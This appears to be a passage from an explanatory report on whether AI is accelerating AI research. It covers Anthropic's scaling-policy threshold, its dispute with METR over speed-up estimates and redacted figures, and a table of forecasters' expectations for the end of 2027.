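Companies may not want to share this evidence. Cunningham and colleagues count the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency among the biggest unknowns. Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of that rate to avoid helping other developers. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A yearly growth factor would reveal much less than the methods behind it, so companies could probably publish that number with little risk. Mowshowitz supports having Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full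 report.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages the risks of its models, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI automation, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, is responsible. An earlier version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and Anthropic clarified the wording in April 2026 after questions from readers.

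The dispute with METR began with the August 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic put the speed-up at less than twofold. Brinsa writes that in the private version, the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded twofold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its review, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

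Anthropic has since partly conceded the point. Early in November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it said that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The remaining disagreement is about whether AI had already doubled the pace by then, and Cotra thinks it probably had.

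Part of this disagreement could come from using different baselines. METR compares recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If an index rose 15 points a year on average but 18 points a year in its fastest sustained period, a new rate of 30 would be double the average but only about 1.7 times the fastest sustained rate.

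Meeting the threshold is weak evidence for a tenfold claim, because Anthropic can meet it with an expected doubling and the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause. The threshold is still a useful early warning, since progress can speed up long before AI takes over all the research. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility and recommended that the company report more leading indicators.

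### What each side expects by the end of 2027

Jack Clark's forecast is harder to refute than some of the others. He gave a 30% chance that AI research with no human involvement will take place by 2027, and that estimate could be reasonable whether or not it happens. Cunningham and colleagues want better incentives for people to take part in prediction markets. These markets would produce many forecasts that researchers could score together.

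In the table below, every entry in the last column is inferred from the person's or group's arguments. In the middle column, "inferred" marks expectations they did not tie to the end of 2027.

| Who | Expected by the end of 2027 | Result that should change their mind |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | AI is superhuman at anything digital | models still fail at many ordinary office jobs |
| Cotra | superintelligence, if the acceleration compounds as in her naive extrapolation | Anthropic's pace is still only about twice the old one |
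| Lifland and colleagues | a superhuman AI researcher, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown | experts still reject most research that agents do alone |
| Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | Claude leads Anthropic's research and plausibly does nearly all of it | Claude's share of the research levels off early in 2027 |
| *METR Time Horizons* | time horizons are growing more slowly than tenfold a year | tenfold growth continues after reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute |
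| Cunningham and colleagues | self-sustaining acceleration is possible, but the loop was too weak for it in 2026 (inferred) | a trial finds that each ECI point still adds much less than 15% to research effort, even with the newest models |
| Naam | rapid progress that needs ever more resources (inferred) | the pace keeps doubling while staff, spending and compute grow no faster than before |
| Lambert | large gains from refining existing methods, without runaway growth (inferred) | agents make several discoveries as important as reasoning models, with little human help |
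| Kapoor and colleagues | much better models, but slower change in society (inferred) | treatments reach patients almost as much faster as AI improves, without major reforms |
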